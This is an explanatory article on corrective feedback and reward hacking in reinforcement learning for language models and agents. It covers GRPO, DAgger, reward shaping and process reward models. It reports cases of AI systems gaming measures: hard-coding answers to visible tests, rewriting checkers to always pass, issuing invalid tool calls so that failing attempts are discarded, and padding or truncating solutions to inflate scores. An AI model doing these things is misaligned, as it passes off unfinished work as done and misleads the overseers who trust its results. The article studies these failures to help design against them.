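# Immediate corrective feedback for learned systems, and when they game the measure they are shown

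## What is immediate corrective feedback, and what is the displayed measure?

Immediate corrective feedback is information about an error that reaches a system while it is still working, in time to affect what it does next. A teacher gives a pupil this kind of feedback by stopping a wrong calculation at the second line instead of marking the finished sheet. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer, can also receive it. Most of the research discussed here concerns language models, which produce text one word at a time, and agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files or search the web.

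The designers or users of a system have a goal for it, such as "working software" or "a helpful answer". Such goals are hard to compute, so designers base feedback on a signal that stands in for the goal, such as a count of passed tests, a user's rating, or the verdict of a monitor (a second system that inspects the first one's outputs or internal signals and flags unwanted behaviour). The displayed measure is the signal that the system trains on or can see. A held-out measure is a second measure of the same goal that the system neither sees nor trains on.

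A system games the displayed measure when it raises the measure in a way that does not serve the goal. This is usually called reward hacking, which Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) define in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* as exploiting flaws in a training environment to get high reward without fulfilling the human intent behind it. A related term, over-optimisation, means pushing a measure past the point where further gains start to undermine the goal.

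Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an early case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. It received points immediately for each target, but those points did not measure how well it raced.

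This leaves two questions. Does immediate feedback improve what a system learns and does? And when does the system pursue the measure instead of the goal? They need separate answers because the same signal can have both effects. A failing test can help an agent find a bug in its code, or it can merely reveal which answer the test expects.

### An invented example: ten visible tests, ten hidden ones

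Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that converts a written duration to minutes, so that "1h 30m" gives 90. Hours and minutes are whole numbers, and either may be missing. The developer supplies 10 tests, each with a duration and its expected result. The agent can read these tests and run them any number of times, but cannot edit them. Another 10 tests of the same requirement are hidden from the agent. The displayed measure is the number of visible tests the function passes, and the held-out measure is the number of hidden tests it passes. The goal is a function that converts every permitted duration correctly.

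The agent's first version assumes that both parts are always present. It passes 8 visible tests and crashes on "45m" and "2h". The test report lists these two inputs and the line where the code broke. In one run, the agent finds the wrong assumption and rewrites the function to count a missing part as zero. In another, it adds two lines at the top that return 45 for "45m" and 120 for "2h". Both runs end with 10 visible tests passed, but four of the hidden tests contain a duration with only one part.

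| Version of the function | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Real repair: a missing part counts as zero | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard-coding: two answers written in | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Attempted repair with a slip | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The last row shows another run, in which the agent tries to write a general rule, but the rule reads only one digit when the input contains only hours. The function therefore handles "2h" but fails on the hidden inputs "12h" and "24h".

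Hard-coding of this kind happens in practice. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues the shortcuts software agents take to satisfy an automatic check, lists it as "visible-test overfitting". The telltale sign is code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) also uses visible and hidden tests. It sets agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent may run the visible tests and revise its code over a fixed number of rounds. In a database task, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while the hidden tests combine these operations in a single query. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate, and even the strongest models in the study had a positive gap. By that formula, the real repair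 above has a gap of 0, the hard-coded version 0.4 and the version with the slip 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test results as gaming, because their hidden tests demand nothing beyond the written specification and a program that meets it passes both sets. This shows that the program falls short, but not why. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, warn that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes produce the same pattern. When they tested models on standard programming problems, they showed up to three test cases per problem, hid the rest, and had another language model read each solution and flag it only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers that could not generalise. The monitor's labels agreed moderately to substantially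 with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Khalifa and colleagues have the stronger argument. A gap shows how far the displayed measure overstates the quality of the work, but establishing that a model gamed the measure also requires examining the code.

### Learning by reinforcement

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's introductory course on reinforcement learning, defines a policy as the rule a system uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A reward is a number that rates what the system did. An outcome reward scores a whole rollout once, at its end, while a step reward, also called a process reward, scores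 one step within it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error on such numbers. The system makes attempts, and the training procedure scores them and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. In the simplest version, which OpenAI's *Part 3* derives, the procedure pushes the weights toward every action in an attempt, in proportion to the attempt's total reward. In practice, it first subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward the policy earns from the same starting point. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, those below it become less likely, and those that match it change nothing. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the average.

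Language-model training often uses a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which takes its average from several attempts at the same task. In the form given by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the advantage of attempt *i* in a group of *G* attempts is

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the reward of that attempt. The variant in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It adds two brakes as well: a limit on how much any one update can gain by changing the policy, and a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

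Suppose the developer now trains the agent on the duration task, with the number of visible tests passed as the reward. A group of four attempts might contain the real repair (10), the hard-coded version (10), the unchanged first version (8) and a badly broken one (4). The mean is 8, so the advantages are +2, +2, 0 and −4. Training therefore reinforces the real repair and the hard-coded version equally. The hidden tests would distinguish the two, but they aren't used in the calculation.

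If all four attempts had scored the same, GRPO would have given each an advantage of zero, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the group, however wrong the attempts were. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it cannot identify which tokens were responsible for the result. In this example, the two hard-coded lines get as much credit as the sound code around them.

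### When feedback arrives, what it says and what it changes

"Immediate" describes only the timing of feedback. The duration tests return results within seconds of each edit, whereas an outcome reward comes after the attempt is over. Feedback also varies in how detailed it is, what the system loses by it and whether the system can influence it, and a designer can set each of these separately. For example, feedback can be immediate but consist only of the word "wrong", or arrive late with a page of detailed criticism.

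Hübotter and colleagues emphasize the second property, how much information the feedback contains. A pass-or-fail reward indicates whether an attempt was wrong, while text feedback can explain what went wrong. One of their examples is an error message that reports a division by zero, the line of code where it occurred and the last input the program processed. Their method uses self-distillation, which trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when given extra information. Here the extra information is the error message, which the model sees next to its own earlier attempt. More detailed feedback is not necessarily safer, though. In the duration example, a report that names the failing input and the expected answer helps the agent find the wrong assumption, but it also gives the agent everything it needs to write the two hard-coded lines.

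Influence matters when a system can change its score by means other than doing the work better or worse. An agent that cannot see a test has little to aim at beyond the requirement itself. If it can read the test, it can fit its code to the listed cases, and if it can edit the test, it can pass without writing working code. Khalifa and colleagues built their main environment around the ability to edit the test. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the numbers and the target and one with the checking program. It can find a valid expression, but it can also change the target to something easier or rewrite the checker so that it always reports success. A model can influence human raters in a different way, by agreeing with a mistaken opinion to win approval.

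Feedback during training changes the model's weights, so its effect carries over to later tasks. During a session, an agent with fixed weights only reads the feedback. The test report becomes part of the text the model is responding to, and its effect normally ends with the session. The agents in SpecBench therefore learn nothing lasting from their visible tests. They can still game those tests, but the tendency must come from their earlier training and from the instructions and tests in front of them. In training, the reward itself can make gaming more frequent, as the four attempts above show.

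The two settings can be close together. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into reward signals and releases new weights as often as every five hours. One user's actions in a session can therefore change the model that other users get later the same day.

### Three senses of "without penalty"

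The cost of feedback needs more care, because a correction "without penalty" can mean three different things.

Corrective feedback can be given without deducting reward. An agent whose first version of a function failed two tests still receives the full 10 points after repairing it. Alternatively, the designer can subtract points for bad behaviour. For instance, when a monitor flags an attempt, the designer can subtract a fixed amount once the suspicion score passes a threshold, or an amount proportional to the score; Wong and colleagues compare both. Even without a deduction, an attempt can have a negative advantage, because training subtracts the group's average from each score. In a group that scores 10, 10, 10 and 6, the mean is 9, so the last attempt has an advantage of −3. Subtracting one point from all four would leave every advantage unchanged.

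It can also mean that the designer leaves the attempt out of training. Wong and colleagues use the term screening for dropping the attempts that the monitor flags. A dropped attempt doesn't change the weights, whereas an attempt kept with a reward of zero counts as below average whenever others in its group succeed. A policy that is about to fail can therefore benefit from having its attempt dropped. Jackson and colleagues discarded attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

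Finally, it can mean that the system may repair its work and continue after an error, and that only the final state of the work counts. The agent in the duration example can do this, as can the agents in SpecBench until they run out of rounds. Repair still takes time and steps. The agent may also use the opportunity to write the two hard-coded lines instead of making the real repair. This sense does not imply the other two. A developer can let an agent fix its code and still deduct a point for each failed test run, or deduct nothing but stop the attempt at the first error.

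## Why should feedback that comes sooner teach more?

When an attempt at a task fails, the learner has to work out which of its actions caused the failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as the learner takes more actions between the mistake and the feedback, so early feedback leaves fewer actions to consider. Feedback during the task can also address situations that the learner's own mistakes created, which never appear in an example of a correct answer.

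### One wrong step in ten

Suppose a model solves a problem in ten steps. Each step has a 90 percent chance of being right, independent of the other steps, and the final answer is right only if all ten steps are. In one attempt, the model makes a single mistake, at step 7.

An outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives this attempt 0. The model's average reward is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the attempt has an advantage of about −0.35. Training applies this same advantage to every step, so it makes the nine correct steps less likely along with the mistake at step 7. With a step reward of 1 for each right step and 0 for each wrong one, the average at each step is 0.9, so the nine correct steps have an advantage of +0.1 each and step 7 has −0.9.

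The outcome reward still favours the correct step on average. When step 7 is right, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, about 0.39, which is slightly above the overall 0.35, so a correct step 7 earns an average of about +0.04. In any single attempt, however, it gets either +0.65 or −0.35, depending on the other nine steps. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the total reward of a sampled attempt as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of what an action is worth. The survey also finds that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models relies on such totals. A learned value function, which estimates how much reward the policy can still expect from a given point, can reduce the variance, but few current methods use one to assign credit.

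The noise grows with the length of the task. Suppose the learner instead receives only the total number of correct steps as its outcome reward. In a ten-step task, that total is step 7's score plus nine others, which are noise when judging step 7. Each score has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Since the steps are independent, the other nine have a combined variance of 0.81, or a standard deviation of 0.9. Getting step 7 right raises the total by 1. In a hundred-step task it still raises the total by 1, but the other 99 steps have a combined variance of 8.91, or a standard deviation of about 3.

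In general, the noise has variance (T − 1)σ², where T is the number of steps and σ² is the variance of one step's score. Averaging over n attempts divides this variance by n, so the learner needs 11 times as many attempts in the longer task to see the effect of one step equally clearly. A step reward avoids this noise because it doesn't include the other steps' scores.

A pass-or-fail reward makes long tasks even harder to learn. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, a ten-step attempt succeeds about a third of the time and a hundred-step attempt about once in 38,000. Nearly every group of attempts at the longer task would contain only failures, and GRPO would give each of those attempts an advantage of zero.

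This example makes the step reward look better than it often is, because it assumes that someone can score each step correctly and that the steps are independent. In a real calculation, step 8 may correctly use a wrong number from step 7, and the grader has to decide whether that counts as a second mistake.

The gain in this example also has little to do with when the feedback arrives. A grader who marks the ten steps after the attempt ends supplies the same ten advantages as one who marks them along the way. Timing matters when a correction changes what the learner does next, and therefore what it can learn from.

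### Correction on the learner's own path

In imitation learning, a system learns by copying an expert instead of collecting rewards. In the simplest version, pure imitation (or behavioural cloning), the designer records the situations an expert met and the action the expert took in each, then trains a policy to predict those actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses why this often fails and proposes a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation").

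Suppose the policy chooses wrongly with probability e in the kinds of situation the expert visited. Once the policy acts alone, its own actions determine which situations it faces next. After one mistake, it may face a situation the expert never reached, and with no example to follow, it is likely to err again. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the policy's total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to eT². The T is squared because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability e, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

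For e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which allows every step to be wrong. The actual number depends on whether the policy recovers after a mistake. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake gets about 37 of the 100 steps wrong on average, while one whose mistakes don't lead to others gets 1 wrong.

| Steps | Mistakes stay isolated (eT) | No recovery after the first mistake | Bound for pure imitation (eT²) |
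|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Making the task ten times as long multiplies isolated mistakes by ten and unrecovered ones by about seventy. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a case of sequence prediction in which the learner uses its own previous output as input. With these numbers, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, fewer than 37 because a second mistake there can cancel the first.

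DAgger changes which situations the training data contains:

1. The expert performs the task, and the designer trains a first policy on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert states the right action for each situation the policy got into.
4. The designer adds these corrections to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

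After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most ueT plus a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.01 × 100 = 1 mistake. If the expert needs up to five steps to recover from a wrong action, the figure is 5. If a single wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. DAgger therefore has a guaranteed advantage when the expert can recover quickly, as when a driver drifts towards the edge of the road, but not when a mistake is irreversible, as when the car goes over a cliff.

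Using 0.01 in both formulas also favours DAgger. For pure imitation, e is the error rate in situations the expert visits, but for DAgger it is the error rate of the best single policy across all the situations the successive learners reached, including near-crashes and dead ends. A simple policy may not achieve an error rate as low as one in a hundred across all of these. DAgger also needs the expert throughout training, whereas pure imitation needs only a recording.

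Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the correct steering for each image, and the policy was a simple linear controller. Training on more expert laps did not reduce the falls under pure imitation, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained by pure imitation often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further back and the data contained no example of getting free.

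The benefit was smaller in the third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 percent. In that test, the policy's earlier choices affected its input only through its guess at the previous letter. A language model writing a long solution is closer to the kart driver than to the handwriting reader, because everything it has written becomes part of what it reads next. Training it only on finished, correct solutions gives it few examples of recovering from its own errors.

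DAgger doesn't require immediate corrections either, because the expert can label a lap after it ends. The essential property is that the corrections apply to situations the system itself produced, and immediate correction has this property automatically because it happens while the system is working. If the mistake is recoverable, the system can also practise the recovery.

### When a bonus for progress backfires

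An expert who can name the right action at every step is often unavailable. A designer who still wants early feedback may add a bonus for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. The main danger is that the system learns to collect the bonus without making real progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle around the starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. The CoastRunners boat exploited a similar flaw in its reward by circling a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly.

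Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to close this gap in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer first gives each state s (the situation the agent is in) a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher the more promising the state looks. An agent that moves from s to s′ then receives the bonus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The theorem is that adding this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

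A loop between two states, A and B, shows what the subtraction does. A has potential 1, and B, which is nearer the goal, has potential 2. The table compares a bonus given only for progress with the bonus in the theorem.

| Move | Progress only | With subtraction, γ = 1 | With subtraction, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 1.8 − 1 = +0.8 |
| B to A | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |
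| Whole loop | +1 | 0 | 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.19 |

With a bonus for progress only and no discounting, an agent that goes round 50 times collects 50 points, which is more than the reward of 10 for reaching the goal. With the subtraction, the move back to A exactly cancels the gain.

With the −0.19 in the last column, an agent that circles forever collects bonuses of −0.19 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = −1. An agent that goes straight from A to the end also collects −1, as long as the end state has potential 0, so the −0.19 does not penalize looping. Every path from a given start has the same total because, when the discounted bonuses are added up, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign at the same weight. Only the starting potential remains, as −Φ(s₀), and the agent can't influence where it starts. The bonus therefore shifts the total of every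 policy by the same amount and cannot change their order.

The final potential must be the same, normally zero, however the attempt ends. Otherwise the agent could gain extra reward by stopping in a state that looks promising. Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

The theorem shows that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, but that reward may itself be bad. In the duration task, the real repair and the hard-coded function both pass 10 visible tests, so they would remain tied after the developer added any bonus of this kind. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Poorly chosen potentials leave the optimum unchanged but can still mislead the learner for a long time.

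### Getting step rewards out of outcomes

One natural potential is the value of a state, which is the total expected reward from following a given policy from that state on. With this potential and no discounting, a step's ordinary reward plus its bonus equals, on average, the step's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. A designer can estimate these advantages without a human grader by running many continuations from a given step and comparing how they end.

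The subtraction, which compares each step with the policy's usual behaviour, is again essential. Some methods omit it and reward each step with its Q-value, the total reward the policy can expect after taking that step. Jia and colleagues prove that this can select the wrong policy. For example, suppose a policy always opens a two-step task with a familiar method and earns 0.6. If it tried a newer opening, it would always botch the second step and get 0, although the right second step would earn 1.

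| Opening, then the best second step | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| Newer method | 0 + 1 = 1 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 1 |

The familiar method ranks first by Q-value because the Q-values include its 0.6 twice, but the newer method ranks first by advantage, with the correct margin of 0.4.

If outcomes can yield sound step rewards, a learner may not need separate step labels. Jia and colleagues argue that learning from outcomes need not be much harder, statistically, than learning from step labels. Their learner has a fixed collection of past attempts, each with only a total reward. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the sums match the recorded totals, then treats those step rewards as if someone had supplied them. Similarly, a shopper who has kept only the totals of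 many receipts can work out the price of each item if the items recur in different combinations.

The result depends on several assumptions. The total must be the sum of the step rewards, and the true step rewards must be among the candidates that the learner considers. The current state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. The recorded attempts must also cover the actions that a better policy would take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by a number C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contains that pair. With n recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in judging a policy is then at most of the order of

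H^(3/2) × √(C / n)

leaving out a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. This grows as a power of the length instead of exponentially, which is the sense in which outcomes are "not much harder". The power is not small, however. To keep the same guarantee for a task ten times as long, n must grow a thousandfold, even if C stays the same. That is a limit on how bad things can get, and the real requirement may be much lower.

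Coverage is the assumption that fits language models worst. In a maze, many routes pass through the same junction, so the data can cover each junction without containing every complete route. For a language model generating one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far, and two attempts that have diverged never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their C then essentially becomes a ratio for whole attempts. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each token in a solution, the ratio is 2¹⁰, about a thousand, after ten tokens and about 10³⁰ after a hundred. Jia and colleagues conclude that any practical gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. That conclusion is therefore better supported for robots, where states recur, than for text. Outcomes may still carry usable information about steps in text. *Inducing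 Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on outcomes alone also made models better at checking single steps, though less so in agent tasks than in mathematics.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) later found that the equivalence can fail when a learner gathers its own data as it goes. Outcomes still suffice if one fixed spread of data could cover everything that any candidate policy might do, though the number of attempts guaranteed to be enough is larger than the best comparable guarantee for step rewards by roughly a factor of the task's length. But they also construct a family of two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. With a reward at each step, a learner can get within ε of the best policy in about d²/ε² attempts. With only the total reward, every method needs a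 number of attempts that grows exponentially in d.

The gap comes from the shape of the reward, which makes the total as hard to learn from as a known problem where the reward stays flat over most of the available choices. It can't come from noise accumulating over a long attempt, since these tasks have only two steps. Chen and colleagues also show that a learner that fits step rewards first and explores afterwards can get stuck and never gather the information it lacks, although a similar method works on a fixed dataset. The learner has to update its reward estimates and its exploration plan together.

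A learner that sees the correct steps is in a stronger position than one that sees only numerical rewards. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider a learner that must predict the final token after an unknown next-token rule is applied T times in a row. If the learner sees the whole chain during training, the number of examples it needs does not depend on T. If it sees only the end, the number can follow almost any rate from no growth to growth in proportion to T, depending on the family of rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends the whole-chain result to a learner that receives its examples one at a time, under a stricter limit on how complex the rules can be.

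These proofs assume that every example follows, without error, one rule from a family of limited complexity, and that each question has a single correct answer. Under these assumptions, worked steps can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor as large as the length of the chain, but for some families of rules the final answers alone are enough, however long the chain gets.

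## Do rewards for single steps improve language models?

The proofs above assume that the worked steps are correct. In practice, step rewards usually come from a process reward model, a trained model that reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. These rewards have improved language models on some tasks, mostly in mathematics. But a process reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to write steps that score well without solving the problem.

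### Building a process reward model

A designer starts with a large set of solutions and needs a label for every step. Human annotators can mark each step right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. The cheaper method samples continuations from each step. If six of eight continuations from step 3 reach the known answer, the label for that step is 0.75.

This label measures whether the model can still succeed, not whether the step is right. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct step. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true rate is 0.75. Yang and colleagues cite work that found such labels often inferior to human ones and proposed combining the two.

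The designer then trains a language model to predict the labels. This model, the scorer, can pick the best of many solutions written by another model, the solver. Its scores can also serve as the reward for training the solver. During training, the solver can learn to repeat any work the scorer wrongly rewards, but it can't adapt to the scorer's mistakes when the scorer only picks among solutions, because the solver's weights stay fixed.

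### Results from choosing among answers

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Final-answer feedback led to about as many right answers and needed fewer labels. But low error in the reasoning required either step labels or a learned scorer that gave similar feedback. The paper's best methods lowered the final-answer error from 16.8 percent, the best earlier result, to 12.7 percent. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent.

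In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) worked on a larger scale and with harder problems. Their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and OpenAI released the labels as the dataset PRM800K. For each of 500 competition problems, a solver wrote 1,860 solutions. Taking the most common answer solved 69.6 percent of the problems. A scorer trained only on final answers picked a right solution for 72.4 percent, and a process reward model, trained on the step labels, picked one for 78.2 percent. The two scorers had different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of step labels, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels. Lightman and colleagues did not train the solver on the scores.

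Later work has confirmed this use. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers per problem. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, a single answer was right 42.4 percent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 percent, and the scorer's choice 62.6 percent. On the easier GSM8K, the scorer's choice was right 91.6 percent of the time, a smaller gain over the most common answer's 89.7 percent.

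### DeepSeek's objections and practice in 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against step rewards when it trained its reasoning model R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons. First, it is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, they argue that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process. They still considered these models good at ranking finished answers, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

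Most published training methods in 2026 still follow DeepSeek's choice, although the survey by Yang and colleagues can't rule out that companies use step rewards without saying so. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) describes process reward models as fast becoming central to reasoning systems, but this includes their use in search and selection as well as training.

### How padding raises the total

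Suppose a scorer rates the four steps of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, with the error in the third step. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the solution earns 2.8. If the solver adds two empty steps, such as sentences that restate the problem, and the scorer rates each of them 0.9, the reward rises to 4.6, although the solution is still wrong. A correct four-step solution with 0.9 for every step earns only 3.6.

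| Solution | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.9 |
| One wrong step in four | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| The same with two empty steps | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| One empty step and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

The padding resembles the bicycle rider's circles because each step adds reward that no later step subtracts. Subtracting a group average doesn't help, since the padded solution still scores above the others in its group. Taking the mean weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The product and the minimum both make padding useless, but the last row shows that a single empty step scores as well as a correct solution under the minimum and better under the product.

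### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with step rewards to adding them up. They noticed that people who use these scorers to choose among answers typically judge a solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning sums the scores. Their min-form method uses the minimum in training too. It credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. It gives every later step zero, because later steps can't change the minimum.

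Their scorer gives wrong steps negative scores because an error should get less credit than a later step that gets zero. On a scale from −1 to 1, the four steps above might score 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.8. In the sum-form, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

| Step | Score | Sum-form credit | Sum-form credit with two empty steps added | Min-form credit, with or without them |
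|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |

In the sum-form, padding raises the wrong step's credit from 0 to 1.6. The min-form prevents this, but it penalizes the two correct steps as much as the wrong one, so it loses some of the precision that step rewards were meant to provide.

To implement the method, Cheng and colleagues replace each score r_i with a weighted score and leave the rest of the training code unchanged:

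r_i* = r_i × exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

Lower scores get more weight, and as the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step. How well this protects against padding with empty steps depends on T. At T = 1, which Cheng and colleagues use in an illustration, the weighted scores of the four steps add up to −0.20, and adding two empty steps raises the total to about zero. At T = 0.1, the total is −0.80 with or without the empty steps.

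In an example from a real training run, the solver wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Under the sum-form, the thinking steps had advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative advantages. The model trained on this signal learned to think about the problem without solving it. Under the min-form, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.

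Cheng and colleagues tested both forms on three base models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. With the sum-form, training collapsed almost immediately. With the min-form, step rewards alone reached about the same accuracy as rewards for checked final answers, in roughly 30 percent of the training steps. Their best model was trained with both kinds of reward, using only 10 percent of the final-answer checks, and averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Final-answer checks also failed in some runs, where the checker accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct and training collapsed within five updates.

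### When an empty answer scores best

Scoring a solution by its lowest step reward penalizes wrong steps but not missing ones. Cheng and colleagues saw models shrink their solutions to a single step, or to none. They countered the single-step solutions by calculating the baseline per token and dividing it by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

Tiwari and colleagues observed a similar result with a different scorer. Using step scores as the only reward, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. They attribute about 43 percent of the gain in reward to style. When the reward was the last step's rating from a scorer that estimated the chance of success, the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. They also trained a model on the lowest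 step score from a scorer built to find the first error, and it wrote very little, which left few places for an error.

A model this small would solve few AIME problems under any reward, so the low accuracy alone is weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that the scorer's ratings became nearly perfect without a matching gain in accuracy. A possible cause is that the ratings depend too little on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, the error-finding scorer's ratings mostly stayed high, so it would probably also give high ratings to answers that avoid the question.

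### Repeated critiques and repeated steps

A model can also pad its answer by repeating something that earned a reward the first time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* while training a judge, a model that compares two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. A judge can guess the right verdict half the time, so a reward for the verdict alone also reinforces bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26 percent of the cases where its verdict was right, and a smaller judge did so in 44 percent.

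Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for the critique. A wrong verdict earns 0, and a right one earns 1, plus the bonus if the critique's main points match a human critic's closely enough. They measured the match with the F1 score, which balances recall (the share of the human's points that the judge found) against precision (the share of the judge's points that match the human's). They report that the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 64.8 percent. However, the seven scores they list for the better model average 63.4, so the gain appears to be 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Accuracy rose on every benchmark.

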